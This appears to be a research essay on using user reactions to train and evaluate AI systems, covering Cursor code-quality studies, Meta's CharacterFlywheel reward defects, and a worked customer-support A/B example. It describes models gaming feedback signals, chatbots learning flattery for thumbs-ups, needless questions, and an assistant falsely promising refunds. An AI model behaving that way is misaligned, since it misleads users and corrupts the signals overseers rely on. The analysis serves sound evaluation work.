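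Some problems with AI-written code take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and both increases lasted. Further analysis suggested that these problems then slowed the projects down.

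The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the effect. Those that adopted it did so by March 2025, a year before Jackson and colleagues described their training method. The results therefore don't show that training on users' reactions made the code worse. They do suggest that developers keep code with problems they can't yet see, and that code would earn a reward based on the first hour.

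Users may also become more forgiving as the volume of code grows. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that a heavier review load can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed changes that the company merged stayed almost flat, even though changes written by AI were larger. But the company had begun sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a merge no longer meant that a person had checked the code.

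That company saw no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the lighter review caused no obvious damage. But a model trained on merges would have received the same reward for each merge even though the standard for merging had changed. Cursor's claim is most convincing for faults that users notice quickly enough to object to.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta tried a wider range of signals for its chat characters and eventually gave them a smaller role. In their March 2026 report, Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind the characters. They trained separate models to predict five user reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

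Predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up were the most reliable. They largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices, but Nie and colleagues found four defects that made the user signals unsuitable as a direct reward:

| Defect | What happened | What a chatbot could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignored an early clarifying question and rewarded the final answer | Give a long answer without asking |
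| Ending bias | Users often left a thumbs-up as they said goodbye | Use flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Nothing reliable about quality, because the score mostly reflects the activity |
| Confounding context | Scores depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns | Little about which reply was good |

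The first defect is that Meta's thumbs-up model undervalued questions because they rarely gained points. Cursor had the reverse problem, with Composer asking too many questions because a question couldn't lose points. In both cases, the reward was for the final product, with no credit for finding out what the user wanted. The second defect is the one Han and colleagues found with hearts.

Meta optimised Version 12 too heavily for a reward model's scores. Before releasing a version, Meta calculates its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50 to 65 per cent. Version 12's was 70.7 per cent under a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 per cent under one trained on internal test conversations.

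In the A/B test, version 12 raised the breadth of engagement by 0.05 per cent and lowered its depth by 2.9 per cent. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent. Version 12 also overused emojis. The scores from the continue and thumbs-up models had trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so they did not clearly indicate these problems.

Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim to keep win rates around 60 per cent and below 65. The next three versions followed this rule and engagement improved again, but the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone. Version 12 also doesn't show how much harm user signals in particular cause, because Nie and colleagues attribute its failure to overfitting the reward model.

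Because of the failure and the four defects, Meta decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward. It now uses the continue and thumbs-up predictions to help rank candidate answers, and trains the model on the best ones. A ranking can only choose among answers the model has already written, so picking the best of four can at most quadruple the share of flattering farewells in one round. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. Even with ranking, a bias can grow quickly over several rounds, as in the earlier flattery example, so the developer has to check for it between rounds.

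Meta kept using fresh data when it reduced the role of user signals. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from recent conversations and one on prompts from conversations with older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. Users' messages can therefore be useful training prompts even when users' reactions are poor rewards.

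### Engagement and benefit

Meta's stated goal was engagement. The two engagement measures, breadth and depth, don't track whether users benefited. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose 90 light users spend 10 minutes each with a chatbot and 10 heavy users spend 100 minutes each, for an average of 19 minutes. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 26 minutes, an increase of 39 per cent. Breadth would fall, so it helps to report both. But neither measure shows whether the product is good for its users, since both rise if a lonely user talks to a character every evening instead of seeing friends.

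Some changes that accompanied higher engagement were real improvements. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8, and unnecessary refusals to real users fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent by version 15. Other abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on a difficult maths test, compared with 68.0 per cent for the general-purpose model that Nie and colleagues used as a baseline. That decline may be acceptable in an entertainment product, but a product team couldn't tell from the engagement figures whether it was.

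### A support assistant with conflicting results

Suppose a company tests a new version of its customer-support assistant. It randomly assigns customers to the current version or the new one. Each version handles 50,000 conversations, and customers rate 500 of them. Two weeks after the last conversation, the company also counts how many cases customers reopened within 14 days.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
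|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share | 70% | 78% | +8.0 | +2.6 to +13.4 |
| Cases reopened | 8.0% | 8.9% | +0.9 | +0.6 to +1.2 |

The standard error of each difference comes from the formula

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases. For the ratings, it is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) = 2.8 percentage points.

For reopened cases, it is

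√(0.080 × 0.920/50,000 + 0.089 × 0.911/50,000) = 0.18 percentage points.

The rise in thumbs-up is 2.9 standard errors and the rise in reopened cases is 5.1, assuming each conversation comes from a different customer. Neither rise is likely to be due to chance, so the company has to consider how both could be real.

The new version might tell customers that a refund is on its way when nobody has issued it. They would leave happy, give a thumbs-up and come back a week later. The ratings might also have improved without customers becoming any happier, because only 1 per cent of them rated. A warmer closing message, for example, could make satisfied customers about 1.5 times as likely to rate, relative to dissatisfied ones, which would raise the thumbs-up share from 70 to 78 per cent.

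The new version could still be worth releasing. If the eight-point gain applied to everyone, 4,000 more customers out of 50,000 would have left satisfied, compared with 450 more who reopened their cases. The release would then be worthwhile unless a reopened case did about nine times as much harm as a satisfied customer did good.

But the 4,000 is extrapolated from 500 ratings, which customers gave before they knew whether the assistant had solved their problem. The 450 is a difference between counts that cover every conversation and show what customers did later. Some customers with unsolved problems also give up without reopening the case, so the 450 may understate the harm. The company should hold back the release and find out why more customers return.

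Under the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing ratings, confirming a 0.9-point difference by checking random conversations would take about 15,000 from each version. The company can learn more by reading 200 reopened cases from each. The new version's 450 extra reopened cases are about 10 per cent of its 4,450, so if a single new fault caused them all, it should appear in about 20 of the 200 read from that version.

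If those cases involve false promises of refunds, the company can connect the assistant to the refund records, keep its friendlier tone and test it again. If customers came back because the new version invited them to add questions to the same case, the increase is harmless and the company can release that version. A team that judged the assistant by engagement would have counted the extra visits as a success either way.

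### Signals for training

A signal used directly for training has to be plentiful, arrive quickly and refer to a specific output. Accepted suggestions meet these conditions when they are short. For longer suggestions, a more suitable signal is how much of the text remains after editing, which GitHub began measuring by counting the characters that programmers keep.

Feedback is also more useful when the user is responsible for the result. Dong and colleagues trust programmers' edits for this reason, since a programmer has to turn a flawed suggestion into working code. They propose automatically checking the quality of each edit before the model learns from it, to keep out quick workarounds. A follow-up message that identifies a mistake can also serve as a training signal if the developer first removes personal preferences and polite thanks.

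Composer's broken calls and needless questions show that the reward also has to account for every way the model can respond, including doing nothing. Before using a signal, a developer can list the responses that would receive no score and check whether the model would gain by producing more of them.

Thumbs ratings work better for ranking answers that have already passed a stronger test. In the support example, the company could use predicted thumbs-up ratings to choose between two replies that both describe the refund correctly.

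### Signals for calibration

Delayed surveys and expert audits produce too little data, too slowly, to train a model every few hours, but developers can use them to check how reliable a faster signal is. Suppose users keep 80 per cent of both small and large edits for a day. Experts check a sample of the kept edits and find that 95 per cent of the small ones are sound, but only 70 per cent of the large ones. The developer can then give a reward of 0.95 for a kept small edit and 0.70 for a kept large one, instead of 1 for both.

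These values need regular updating. One of Meta's reward models, trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024, correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of September's choices but only 57.2 per cent of October's. Guessing would get 50 per cent. After it was also trained on the October data, the model predicted 72.1 per cent of October's choices. Nie and colleagues found that each batch of data contained fairly distinct preferences.

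Tests also go out of date, so Cursor refreshes CursorBench, its internal test suite, every few months with tasks from its engineers' own work. Jain also compares the suite's results with live experiments, which can reveal output that an automatic grader approves but developers find worse to work with. When the results conflict, the company knows that either the test or the live signal needs attention.

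### Signals that can block a release

Training shouldn't try to raise a measure that can block a release. OpenAI's A/B tests for GPT-4o didn't meet this standard because they counted the same kind of ratings as its new reward. Reopened cases, random audits and safety tests are better measures for blocking a release. Meta releases a model only if it passes automated safety tests and a review by people who try to provoke harmful answers. Meta could also block releases based on the gap between its two win rates, which would have flagged version 12 before any user saw it.

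The company also needs enough data to detect the harm. With 500 conversations per version instead of 50,000, the standard error for reopened cases would be 1.8 percentage points, and the company would probably miss the 0.9-point rise. A safer rule is to release a version only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.5 points, because too little data would then delay a release instead of letting it through.

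Too many such measures would block good versions. If ten independent measures each give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, at least one will block a harmless release with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent.

A team can limit this by reserving the power to block for a few serious harms and treating other measures as reasons to investigate.

Slow measures are difficult to combine with fast releases. A company that releases a version every five hours would release about 67 before the 14-day count of reopened cases for the first was complete. If each version raised the share of reopened cases by 0.02 percentage points, all 67 would raise it by 1.3 points, but detecting the increase from a single version would take about 29 million conversations per version.

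The company can use quick tests to decide on each release and keep a small random group of customers on an older version for comparison. If the newer versions lead to more reopened cases, the company can stop releasing updates and return everyone to the older version. The comparison won't identify which of the 67 updates caused the increase, so the company may have to discard two weeks of improvements to remove the fault.
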